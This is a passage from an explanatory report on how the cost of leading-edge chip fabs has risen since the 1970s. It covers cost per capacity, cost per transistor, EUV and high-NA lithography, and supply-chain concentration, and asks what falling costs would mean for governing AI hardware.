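# Could the rising cost of chip factories reverse, and what would that mean for governing AI hardware?

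## What is a leading-edge fab, and why does its cost matter for governing AI?

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. A leading-edge fab runs the most advanced manufacturing process in volume production at the time. Fabs can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026). The most advanced ones have grown more expensive for half a century. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the price doubles about every four years. Most chipmakers have stopped building leading-edge fabs over the same half-century.

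These fabs make, among other things, the processors inside AI accelerators, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Many proposals for governing AI start from that hardware, an approach called compute governance. When only a few companies can make a product, a government can license its sale, track where it goes or cut off a buyer. Cheaper fabs could bring in new producers and weaken that control. Whether this happens depends both on whether costs fall and on whether cost is what keeps the number of producers small.

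### How an AI accelerator is made

Engineers first design an accelerator in specialised software, where they lay out its billions of components and test them before any chip is made. Design and manufacturing require such different skills that only a few companies, such as Intel, do both. Nvidia designs chips but owns no fab. It hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For advanced chips, it usually hires Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

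The foundry then builds the chip on the wafer layer by layer, repeating the same cycle dozens of times. In deposition, a machine lays a thin film over the whole wafer. In lithography, another machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film, and a developing chemical washes part of the coating away. Etching then removes the film wherever the coating has left it bare, which leaves the pattern in the film. The fab strips off the rest of the coating and starts the next layer. The early layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the wires between them. A speck of dust at any stage can ruin a chip, which is why the air in a fab holds a thousand times fewer particles than the air in a hospital operating room.

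Leading-edge fabs print a chip's finest layers with extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which uses light of a much shorter wavelength than older machines do and so draws narrower lines. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). It sold 17 of them for €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). The world's entire supply was 44 machines in 2025 and perhaps 65 in 2026, if the count in DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) is right.

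The chip industry names each generation of manufacturing process, or node, in nanometres. The number once gave the size of the smallest feature on the chip. It no longer matches any physical dimension, and a "3 nm" process is just a later generation than a "5 nm" one.

A fab's output depends on its capacity and its yield. Capacity is the number of wafers the fab begins processing each month, measured in wafer starts per month. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a fab starts 1,000 wafers a month, each wafer holds 60 large accelerator dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer), and 70% of the dies work. The fab then produces 42,000 good dies a month. At a yield of 35%, it would need 2,000 wafer starts a month and roughly twice the equipment to produce the same number. A producer with poor yield therefore has to pay for a much larger fab to get the same output.

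To become an accelerator, a good die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so the maker surrounds it with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips with wires running vertically through them. Processors and memory require such different manufacturing processes that they cannot share one piece of silicon. They are joined afterwards through advanced packaging, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

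So an accelerator depends on a logic fab, a memory fab and a packaging line, and a shortage at any of them delays the finished product. Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, but it has since eased. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026), citing the market-research firm TrendForce, projected that TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS packaging would shrink from about 20% of demand in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

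### How few firms supply each step

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration across the whole supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and United States agencies regard anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. EUV machines score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and high-bandwidth memory 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.2 for packaging and 2.4 for memory.

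Two of the markets have newer figures, both for the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives shares of memory revenue, which lower that index to roughly 3,900. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives TrendForce's ranking of the foundries.

| Step | Suppliers and shares | Period | Source |
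|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 2026 | International Business Times |
| Contract chipmaking, all nodes | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Q2 2026 | The Tribune |
| Advanced chips | TSMC 90% | 2024 | Stanford University |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (rounded) | Q2 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
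| AI accelerators | One designer, about 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

The 72.5% figure understates TSMC's importance to AI, because it covers chips of every generation, including the simple ones used in household appliances. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's 3 nm capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Akimitsu also reports that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge logic production, but that number comes from a 2021 source, so it deserves less weight.

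The same three firms still supply high-bandwidth memory, but their ranking is unstable. SK hynix's share fell from 58% to 50% in one quarter. Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung overtook SK hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of sales against $7.6 billion. The most likely fourth supplier is China's CXMT, which had 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory chip used in the stacks, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

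### Why hardware looks governable

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why a government might focus on hardware before the other inputs to AI. Unlike a chip, an algorithm, dataset or trained model can be copied by anyone at almost no cost once it has leaked or been published. They argue that four properties make computing hardware governable.

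The hardware used to train frontier AI models is detectable because training one takes tens of thousands of chips, in a building that can cover several football fields and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that someone who sees the building cannot tell which programs run in it.

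Computing power is also excludable, since anyone who wants to use it must own chips or rent time on someone else's, and whoever holds the chips can disconnect a customer. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and how fast they exchange data, whereas no comparable measure exists for researchers' talent.

Finally, its supply chain is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues treat this as a property that strengthens the other three. If cheaper fabs led to more producers, it would mainly become harder to track chips from the factory and to stop a sale before it happens. A data centre would still draw the same power however many companies made its chips. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated, for separate reasons. According to Epoch AI, five large cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up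 from 63% in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues caution that the supply chain could change over time, and that this could change how governable AI hardware is. One possible cause that has little to do with cost is China's response to efforts to contain its chip industry. According to Stanford University's review, these efforts are likely to work in the short term, but also to push China towards technology that depends less on the West and is therefore less exposed to Western pressure.

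### From costly fabs to controllable hardware

The reasoning that links the price of a factory to the governance of AI has three premises:

1. Leading-edge fabs cost so much that few firms can build them.
2. Because few firms can build them, few firms produce AI hardware.
3. Because few firms produce it, governments can control who obtains it.

Stated this way, the argument is narrower than the one Sastry and colleagues make. They refer to high barriers to entry in general, and their example is EUV lithography, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The engineering accumulated over that time would remain a barrier even if the factory that houses an EUV machine cost nothing.

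The table gives more reason to doubt the second premise. ASML makes machines but runs no chip fab. Nvidia, which Sastry and colleagues credit with over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design, has no fab either. The cost of building fabs therefore cannot by itself explain why either firm dominates its market. It far more plausibly explains TSMC's position, though other factors may also contribute, such as know-how that a rival cannot simply buy. Machines are also scarce. ASML expects its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, so a newcomer with enough money might still have to wait.

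The third premise depends on more than the number of producers. A government also needs the producers, or one of their suppliers, to be within its reach or an ally's. SMIC, the Chinese foundry in third place, increased its sales by 20% in one quarter, and Washington has no direct authority over it even though it has few rivals. Outsiders get leverage from a bottleneck further up the supply chain. In Akimitsu's account, a supplier whose input nobody can replace has power over everything that needs that input, and this power comes much more from being able to withhold supply than from being able to raise prices. The Dutch government would keep much of its hold over ten new fabs if they all bought EUV machines from ASML, but not if they opened because somebody had found another way to print fine patterns.

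Falling costs would therefore make the first premise false, but the conclusion could still hold. The reverse can happen too, since a state willing to lose money could add a producer even while fabs were getting more expensive.

### Which cost would have to fall?

"Fab costs could reverse" is ambiguous between at least four quantities, and they can move in opposite directions.

Headlines report the price of the newest fab, meaning the total outlay for a plant at the current leading edge. Part of any rise in that price may come from building larger plants, so one might prefer to measure the price per unit of capacity. For example, a hypothetical $20 billion fab with capacity for 40,000 wafer starts per month costs $500,000 per monthly wafer start. If the next fab costs $30 billion but has capacity for 75,000, the total price has risen by half, but the price per monthly wafer start has fallen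 by a fifth, to $400,000.

Both of those measures compare fabs with different capabilities, because the newest fab of 2026 makes better chips than the newest fab of 2016. The fixed-capability cost is what a firm would pay today for a fab that can do what a given older fab could do. This cost could fall for decades even while each new generation of fabs set a record for cost, just as a laptop with the abilities of an old supercomputer gets cheaper every year although new supercomputers do not.

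The entry cost is the least a new producer would have to spend in total to make a given amount of AI computing power. It includes whatever the newcomer cannot buy from others: developing a process, running at poor yield while learning, and perhaps making memory and packaging. The definition doesn't specify a process node, since a producer might make up for weaker chips by making more of them. The entry cost depends on the amount of computing power, because a few thousand accelerators and a few million require very different plants.

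The entry cost matters most for governance because it affects how many others could start producing chips without anyone's permission. The price of the newest fab determines what TSMC and Samsung must spend to stay ahead, and governments can already regulate those firms. A $50 billion price for a leading-edge fab would offer little protection if a $3 billion plant on an older process could supply enough accelerators to train a dangerous model.

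The entry cost could also stay high even if logic fabs became cheap. *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) estimates that, by the end of 2025, high-bandwidth memory made up 63% of spending on components for AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, while packaging made up 15% and logic dies only about 13%. At these shares, halving the price of logic dies would cut the component bill by about 6.5%. The shares reflect purchasing costs more than the up-front investment a newcomer must make, and they include whatever profit memory makers can charge in a shortage. Memory is also made in fabs, so a cheaper way to build fabs would lower the entry cost far more if it worked for DRAM than if it worked only for logic.

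## How fast have fab costs risen, and on which measure?

Of the four costs, only the price of the newest fab has a public record that goes back to the 1970s. The price per unit of capacity has to be calculated from a few scattered statements about plants of known size. The fixed-capability cost and the entry cost have no published series, so they have to be inferred from other evidence.

### Where Rock's law comes from

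Rock's law is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, because Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore credited him with it. Versions of the law differ in which cost doubles and how quickly. In *5 Commandments*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Ross (2003) states that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles every four years. The blog Conversable Economist applies the same rate to the whole plant. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, quoted in the essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, wrote in 2004 that the cost of a plant doubled every three years.

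A cost that doubles every three years rises by 26% a year and grows about 320-fold in 25 years, while one that doubles every four years rises by 19% a year and grows 76-fold. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, found that the investment needed for a leading-edge fab had risen by 11% a year over the previous 25 years. At that rate, the investment doubles every 6.6 years and grows 14-fold over the period. They also cite a rise of 13% a year from 2001 to 2014, or a doubling every 5.7 years, on a measure that includes the cost of developing the manufacturing process.

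The best early evidence on tool prices comes from Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*. When Intel equipped its first factory in 1968, almost any machine cost about $12,000. Moore expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years of his talk, a thousandfold increase in about 29 years, or a doubling every 2.9 years. But wafers had grown from two inches across to eight, giving them sixteen times the area, and machines still processed about as many wafers per hour. Relative to the area of silicon a tool could process, its price had therefore doubled only about every five years.

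### The price of the newest fab

Company statements give prices for only some of the years since 1970. Most of the other prices in the table below come from The Fab's *Two slopes, running in opposite economic directions*, part of an online history of the industry that does not cite a source for each price. Potter's *How to Build a $20 Billion Semiconductor Fab* also gives $4 million for the early 1970s, though both may have taken the figure from the same source. The most recent rows rely on TSMC's account of its Arizona site, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* and TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. The prices are not adjusted for inflation.

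| Year | Fab and node | Wafer starts per month | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | New fab, node not stated | Not stated | $4 million | The Fab |
| 1980 | New fab, node not stated | Not stated | $200 million | The Fab |
| Early 1990s | New fab, node not stated | Not stated | $1 billion | The Fab |
| 1995 | Plants under construction, 250 nm | About 21,700 (eight-inch wafers) | Over $2 billion | Company executive, Moore |
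| 2002 | New fab, 130 nm | Not stated | $2 billion | The Fab |
| 2007 | Intel Fab 32, node not stated | Not stated | $3 billion | Estimate in *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2011 | New fab, 28 nm | Not stated | $5 billion | The Fab |
| 2012 | TSMC Fab 15, node not stated | Not stated | Over $9.3 billion | Estimate in *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2014 | New fab, 16/14 nm | Not stated | $8 billion | The Fab |
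| 2017 | Planned fab, 7 nm | Not stated | $10–12 billion | GlobalFoundries' chief executive, in *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2017 | Planned fab, 5 nm | Not stated | $14–18 billion | GlobalFoundries' chief executive, in *Slowing Moore's Law* |
| 2017 | Planned fab, 3 nm | Not stated | $20 billion | TSMC's founder Morris Chang, in The Fab |
| 2024 | First three Arizona fabs | Not stated | $65 billion, or $21.7 billion each | Company, TSMC |
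| 2025 | New fab, 2 nm | Not stated | $28 billion | The Fab |
| 2026 | One fab module, 2 nm class | About 20,000 | $25–35 billion | Press estimate, Tom's Hardware |
| Output due 2028 | TSMC Fab 25, four fabs, 1.4 nm | About 50,000 | $48.5 billion | Press report, TweakTown |

Even estimates from the same year can differ widely. In 2017, the head of GlobalFoundries expected a 7 nm fab to cost $10–12 billion, while the Semiconductor Industry Association put a next-generation fab at about $7 billion, according to Thompson and Spanuth. Growth rates that depend on one or two such estimates are therefore not very reliable, but rates over several decades are less sensitive to these errors.

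The price of a fab rose 7,000-fold, from $4 million in about 1971 to $28 billion in 2025. It doubled every 4.2 years on average, close to the four years in Rock's law, but the growth was very uneven. The price rose 50-fold between the early 1970s and 1980, so nearly half of the doublings came in about nine years. Some of that early growth may reflect larger plants, since no capacity is given for the $4 million plant.

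The price of a new fab rose 140-fold from 1980 to 2025. It grew 11.6% a year, close to the rate Thompson and Spanuth report, and doubled every 6.3 years. If it had doubled every four years, a new fab would have cost about $490 billion in 2025.

Inflation accounts for part of the rise. *Slowing Moore's Law* converts $2 billion in 2003 to about $3.6 billion in today's money. With that adjustment, the 14-fold rise between 2002 and 2025 becomes less than eightfold, or about 9% a year. The cost of the newest fab has risen greatly on any measure, but for 45 years it has risen considerably more slowly than Rock's law implies.

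### Did costs level off in the late 1990s?

Ross thought the law had already failed by 2003. In a passage that *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces, he points out that the law implied a fab would cost $5 billion in the late 1990s and $10 billion by 2003. (Doubling the 1980 cost of $200 million every four years gives nearly the same numbers.) The market-research firm VLSI Research put the actual price in 2003 at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s.

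The table supports his view. The plants Moore described in 1995 cost over $2 billion, and he expected work on a $3 billion plant to start by 1998, but a 130 nm fab still cost $2 billion in 2002. Since American consumer prices rose by about a fifth between 1995 and 2003, the real price of a new fab probably fell a little over that period.

The price then started rising again, reaching about $3 billion in 2007, $5 billion in 2011 and $28 billion in 2025. Ross was right that fabs had fallen far behind the law, and they never caught up. The $10 billion fab due in 2003 arrived more than a decade late, with the 7 nm generation. But the eight flat years up to 2003 didn't mean that fab costs had stopped rising for good, since they were rising again within about four years. Any future flat stretch calls for the same caution.

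### Cost per unit of capacity

Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of $25–35 billion for 20,000 wafer starts a month, or $1.25–1.75 billion per thousand. TweakTown reports $48.5 billion for about 50,000 wafers a month, which is less per thousand, at $0.97 billion, even though the node is more advanced.

Both calculations are correct, but their inputs are weak. Tom's Hardware gives no source for its range. TweakTown relays a report by the Taiwanese outlet UDN and leaves it unclear whether the 50,000 wafers are the output of one fab or of all four on the site. If all four share that output, each fab would start only 12,500 wafers a month and cost about $12 billion, less than half what Tom's Hardware estimates for an older node. If each fab starts 50,000, the cost drops to $0.24 billion per thousand monthly wafers, about what a plant cost per unit of silicon in 1995. That seems too low to believe.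 The most likely explanation is that the $48.5 billion excludes some of the equipment or the later phases, so the higher range from Tom's Hardware is probably the safer guide to the cost of a complete fab.

Moore's plants can be compared with those built three decades later because he gave their capacity as well as their price. One plant cost $2 billion and started 21,700 eight-inch wafers a month, or $92 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity. A modern twelve-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area, so the equivalent today is about $207 million. The 2026 range is six to eight times as high.

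The total price of a fab rose by a factor of 12.5 to 17.5 between the two dates. Larger wafers account for a factor of about two, since the 2026 module processes roughly twice the area of silicon each month, and inflation accounts for another factor of about two. The price per unit of silicon area has thus risen three- to fourfold in real terms over 31 years, or 3–4.5% a year, which is far smaller than the increase reported in headlines.

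The cost of processing silicon was close to flat for much of the industry's earlier history. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) cites an estimate that wafer-processing cost per square centimetre rose by 5.5% a year from 1983 to 1998, before adjusting for inflation. That estimate counts the area of defective chips, so as yields improved, the cost per square centimetre of working chips rose more slowly.

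Larger wafers kept the increase small. Each new process raised the cost per unit area, but occasional moves to larger wafers lowered it again because a machine could process more silicon in one pass. The last such move, to 300 mm wafers, came around 2002. Intel had expected to adopt 450 mm wafers at its 22 nm node in 2012, but the industry never introduced them, and nothing else has reduced the cost comparably since the move to 300 mm.

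### What an announced sum includes

An investment total can be a poor guide to the price of a fab because the project it covers can change. In 2020, TSMC announced $12 billion for its site in Arizona. By July 2026 the total had reached $265 billion, according to TSMC, but it covered a different project: six logic fabs, two packaging plants, a research centre and several more fabs that TSMC intends to build. The 22-fold increase in six years is therefore not a measure of how much the price of a fab rose.

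TSMC has not said when it will spend the latest $100 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that the pace will depend on demand, and that the pledge followed a trade agreement in which the United States cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods in exchange for $250 billion of planned investment. Such an agreement gives TSMC a reason to announce a large total early. Announced money may go unspent for years. *Slowing Moore's Law* reports that Intel halted work on its Fab 42 in January 2014 after completing about $1 billion of construction.

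Still, the Arizona totals are a check on the press estimate of $25–35 billion per fab. The latest $100 billion is meant to pay for at least four fabs plus packaging plants, so each fab should cost at most $25 billion on average. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the whole plan covers ten fabs and two packaging plants, which gives an average of at most $26.5 billion per fab. Both figures are at or near the bottom of the estimated range. If each fab can start 20,000 wafers a month, the lower end, $1.25 billion per thousand monthly wafer starts, looks more realistic than the upper.

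Other differences are harder to correct for. One announcement may include land, buildings and every machine, while another covers only the first phase. Public money may also pay for part of a fab. New York State reportedly paid $1 billion of the more than $4.6 billion spent on the first stage of GlobalFoundries' fab there. Location also affects cost, and TechInsights' *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) treats it separately from a fab's size and age when comparing the cost of wafers from Arizona and Taiwan.

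### From fabs to wafers and transistors

TSMC does not publish wafer prices by node. Analysts sell estimates, but anyone can roughly calculate how much the fab adds to the cost of a wafer. If a fab runs at full capacity and its owner spreads its price evenly over five years (the life Intel has used for its equipment, according to Thompson and Spanuth), each monthly wafer start yields 60 wafers. At $1.25–1.75 million per monthly start, the fab adds about $21,000–29,000 to the cost of each wafer. The same calculation for Moore's plants gives about $3,500 for an equal area of silicon.

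These figures cover only part of the costs, since they leave out materials, labour, power and research. They are also sensitive to the five-year assumption. Buildings last longer than machines, and once an owner has written off a fab, the wafers it makes carry no depreciation charge. That gives established firms an advantage on older nodes, because a newcomer building the same kind of fab today has to recover its full price.

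Even the high estimate is modest per chip. With the 42 good accelerator dies per wafer from the earlier example, the fab adds about $500–700 to the cost of each die. So the price of a leading-edge fab is a barrier mainly because a producer has to pay tens of billions of dollars before it sells anything.

How a wafer's cost translates into the cost of a transistor depends on how tightly the transistors are packed. Flamm reduces the relationship to two factors:

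*cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of working silicon × silicon area per transistor*

For decades, each new node halved the area per transistor while the processing cost per unit area barely changed, so the cost per transistor roughly halved too. That is a fall of 21% a year with a new node every three years, or 29% with one every two years, the pace from the mid-1990s. The price of a transistor in memory chips fell at a similar rate, roughly 30% a year, from about $0.004 in 1971 to about $0.0000001 in 2000 (data in Hutcheson 2003, in *Moore's Law*). It then fell by more than three quarters in 2001 alone, as the market collapsed, so prices can't be used to measure costs over short periods.

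Fabs could therefore become more expensive while chips became cheaper. TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) goes further and argues that the economics behind rising fab costs made the cost per transistor fall. Ross argues that a $100 billion fab would beat a $10 billion competitor if it made enough transistors per penny and somebody could raise the money to build it.

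### Does the cost per transistor still fall?

Since about 2012, people in the industry have disagreed about whether the cost per transistor is still falling. In an estimate from that year, reproduced in *Slowing Moore's Law*, a consultant expected a logic gate (a small group of transistors) to cost more at 20 nm than at 28 nm. Thompson and Spanuth report that Samsung and the research firm IC Knowledge also believed the cost per transistor had begun to rise. Qualcomm, which designs chips but buys its wafers from foundries, suggested that the 28 nm node, from 2011, might remain the cheapest.

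Intel, by contrast, gave its shareholders figures in 2015 that showed its cost per transistor still falling. In those figures, which Flamm analyses, the area per transistor shrank by an average of 38% at each node from 130 nm to 22 nm. That is less than the traditional 50%, but processing cost per unit area would have had to rise by 61% at each node to cancel out the shrinkage. Flamm finds signs that prices began to fall more slowly for memory, foundry-made chips and Intel's own processors, and notes that the evidence against a slowdown also relates mainly to Intel's processors.

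Part of the disagreement may arise because Intel reported what it cost to make a transistor in its own fabs, whereas Qualcomm pays a price that includes the foundry's profit. A foundry with a gross margin of 50% charges twice its production cost. At a margin of 67.7%, which TSMC reported for the second quarter of 2026, a foundry charges 3.1 times its production cost. An increase in margin from 50% to 67.7% would raise the buyer's price by 55% even if production costs stayed the same.

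Both sides' figures predate the 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm nodes. The prices in The Fab give a rough test for the years since. Between the 28 nm fab of 2011 and the 2 nm fab of 2025, the price rose 5.6-fold in five steps. If the fabs have equal capacity, the fab cost per transistor falls only if each step shrinks the area per transistor by more than 29%. If Intel's earlier 38% shrink had continued, that cost would have fallen by about half in 14 years, or roughly 5% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Even on this assumption, which favours Intel's side, the decline is far slower than the historical 20–30%, and if the area had shrunk somewhat less at each step, the cost would have risen.

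### The cost of an older capability, and the cost of entry

The evidence of a fall is clearest for the fixed-capability cost, at least if capability means output. Fabs processed about 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s and 40 to 50 by 2003, according to the passage from Ross, while a new fab still cost about as much as in the late 1990s. The same money therefore bought more wafers, and each wafer held more and smaller transistors. As long as the cost per transistor fell, the investment needed to produce a given number of transistors a month fell too.

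If capability means a particular old process, the case is weaker. A firm building a 28 nm fab today needs machines suited to 28 nm, and their price depends on demand from other buyers. Thompson and Spanuth mention that demand for older chips had grown so much by 2017 that the equipment to make them was in short supply. Such a shortage can push up the cost of even a mature process for years.

None of these trends shows how much it costs to enter the industry. At $1.25–1.75 billion per thousand wafer starts of monthly capacity, a fab with capacity for 1,000 a month would cost less than $2 billion if costs scaled proportionally, and on the assumptions of the earlier example it would make about 500,000 good accelerator dies a year. Nobody can build a leading-edge fab at that price, because the producer needs at least one whole machine of each kind. It also needs a working process. Thompson and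 Spanuth estimate that designing a new generation and bringing it into production costs roughly as much as the fab itself, about $7 billion in 2017, and a newcomer would have to spend most of that sum however few wafers it planned to make.

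## Why do fab costs rise, and why do so few firms remain?

Each new node requires more work on every wafer, and some of that work requires more expensive machines. Fab costs also depend on which machines chipmakers decide are worth buying, and a larger market lets them pay for better ones. The industry's growth may therefore have caused part of the rise in fab costs.

### What the money buys

Chipmakers rarely publish a breakdown of what a fab costs. A common rule of thumb is that machines account for 70–80% of the cost of a leading-edge fab, and the building and its utilities for the rest. By that rule, a $30 billion fab contains $21–24 billion of machines. The building is still expensive for a factory because it has to supply filtered air, ultrapure water and very steady power, and protect the machines from vibration.

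A wafer now goes through about 5,000 steps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Each machine can handle a limited number of wafers an hour, so if a new process sends each wafer through etching 20% more often, the fab needs 20% more etching machines to start the same number of wafers a month. The price per unit of capacity can therefore rise even if no machine becomes more expensive.

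Extra steps can also reduce yield. If each of 5,000 steps independently ruined one die in 10,000, about 61% of the dies would survive (0.9999 to the power of 5,000). With 10,000 steps of the same quality, about 37% would. A longer process therefore has to be more precise at every step to maintain the same yield.

Most of the machines needed for a new node are types that chipmakers already own. TSMC's 3 nm process reuses 85–90% of the tools from its 5 nm process, which makes converting a 5 nm line to 3 nm fairly cheap, according to Tom's Hardware. A newcomer has no old line to convert, so it must buy all the tools.

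Much of the extra work comes from lithography. The finest feature that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

*k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture*

where the numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k depends on the rest of the process. Ordinary EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, which gives a resolution of 13 nm, according to LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*. That implies a k of about 0.32. To print anything finer with the same machine, a fab needs multiple patterning, which splits one layer into several exposures. Each exposure can bring its own coating, etching and cleaning steps, so the fab needs more of those machines too.

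The alternative is a better lithography machine. High-NA EUV raises the numerical aperture to 0.55, which improves the resolution to 8 nm. LaPedus gives a starting price of $180 million for an ordinary EUV machine and $400 million for a high-NA one. ASML is working on a further version, hyper-NA, which could cost $1 billion.

Thompson and Spanuth attribute the 11% annual rise in fab costs overwhelmingly to lithography. Their data mostly cover the years before 2019, when TSMC first used EUV in production, so the claim may not hold for today's fabs. Ten EUV machines at $200 million each would cost $2 billion, less than a tenth of the price of a $25 billion fab.

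Transistors have also become harder to make. FinFET, the design the industry introduced in 2011, in effect stood the transistor on its side to save space, according to *Economics after Moore's Law*. TSMC's 2 nm process is its first with gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds thin sheets of silicon on every side. Its 1.6 nm process will also move the power wiring beneath the transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *TSMC boosts Arizona fab investment by $100B after strong second quarter* (2026). These changes add work even when lithography stays the same.

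### Why TSMC waited to use high-NA machines

TSMC is ASML's largest customer, but for several years it declined to use high-NA machines in production. In April 2026 Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, called the machines "very, very expensive", according to Patria.cz's *Nové stroje od ASML jsou moc drahé, tvrdí TSMC*. TSMC planned to keep using ordinary EUV even for A13, a 1.3 nm process due in 2029. In June its chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that TSMC was holding off mainly because of the price, and that existing machines with multiple patterning were still good enough, as 快科技's *魏哲家辟谣：台积电已购入High-NA EUV光刻机 但没舍得用* (2026) reports. TSMC had owned a high-NA machine for research since September 2024.

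TSMC could have afforded more of these machines. It planned to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, enough to buy at least 150 at $400 million each. "Too expensive" therefore meant that the machines did not yet save more than they cost.

High-NA machines also have a drawback for AI chips. Their optics shrink the pattern twice as much in one direction as in the other, which halves the area that one exposure can print, from the usual 858 mm² (26 by 33 mm) to 429 mm². Many AI chips are larger than 500 mm², and TSMC expects its shipments of such large dies to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026. A fab would have to print each of these chips in two halves and align the halves precisely, a process called stitching. LaPedus lists this, alongside price, as a possible reason for TSMC's reluctance.

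TSMC expects larger gains for AI chips from putting more dies in one package than from better transistors, according to Techzine's *TSMC* (2026). Nvidia's Vera Rubin combines two large compute dies with eight memory stacks, and TSMC aims to combine ten such dies with twenty stacks by 2028.

In September, ASML and TSMC (2026) announced that TSMC would use high-NA machines in volume production from 2030. They also plan to introduce larger masks, the plates that carry the pattern, by 2033. Larger masks would remove the need for stitching and, according to an ASML executive in 聯合新聞網's *台積電和三星轉向擁抱最先進High NA機台 並攜ASML押注12吋光罩*, raise a machine's output by 40%. A $400 million machine would then cost as much per wafer as a $286 million machine at the old speed.

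Unlike TSMC, Intel already uses high-NA machines in volume for some layers of one processor family, and Samsung plans to use them for memory from 2028, according to Comptoir Hardware's *TSMC prépare les photomasques de 12 pouces pour le High-NA EUV* (2026). TSMC's delay is good evidence that a large buyer can slow the adoption of more expensive tools. But TSMC still intends to buy the machines once they pay for themselves, so the delay is weak evidence that buyers can make fabs cheaper.

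Buyers have less power over the price of machines they already depend on. Shilov (2026), in *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*, writes that ASML plans to charge more for ordinary EUV machines, which could cost TSMC billions. If so, TSMC's own profitability will cause part of the next increase in fab costs, because ASML can charge a rich customer more when that customer has no other supplier.

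### How much more does a fab cost in the United States?

Estimates of the cost gap between the United States and Taiwan differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, said chips cost about 50% more to make in the United States. In 2023 TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said a fab's building and facilities could cost four to five times as much there. In 2025 Lisa Su, the head of the chip designer AMD, said AMD's chips from Arizona cost between 5% and 20% more.

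Huang's and Su's figures can both be right. Suppose a Taiwanese fab costs $20 billion, with $16 billion for machines and $4 billion for the building. If its owner writes off the machines over five years and the building over twenty, the fab costs $3.4 billion a year. The machines cost the same in America, but a building at 4.5 times the price would cost $18 billion. That would raise the total price by 70%, to $34 billion, but the yearly cost by only 21%, to $4.1 billion. The percentage gap in cost per chip would be smaller still if materials and research cost the same in both places.

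Chang's 50% is harder to reconcile with Su's range. He spoke before TSMC's Arizona fab had produced any chips, and Zhang now describes the fab's results as comparable to those of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to Patria.cz. Su's range therefore deserves more weight as an estimate of the cost of a chip, but it greatly understates how much the price of the building matters to a newcomer that has to raise the money in advance.

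### Why large producers have an advantage

Some costs do not depend on how many wafers a firm makes, and developing a process is the clearest example. The average cost of a wafer is

*fixed cost ÷ number of wafers + cost of one more wafer*

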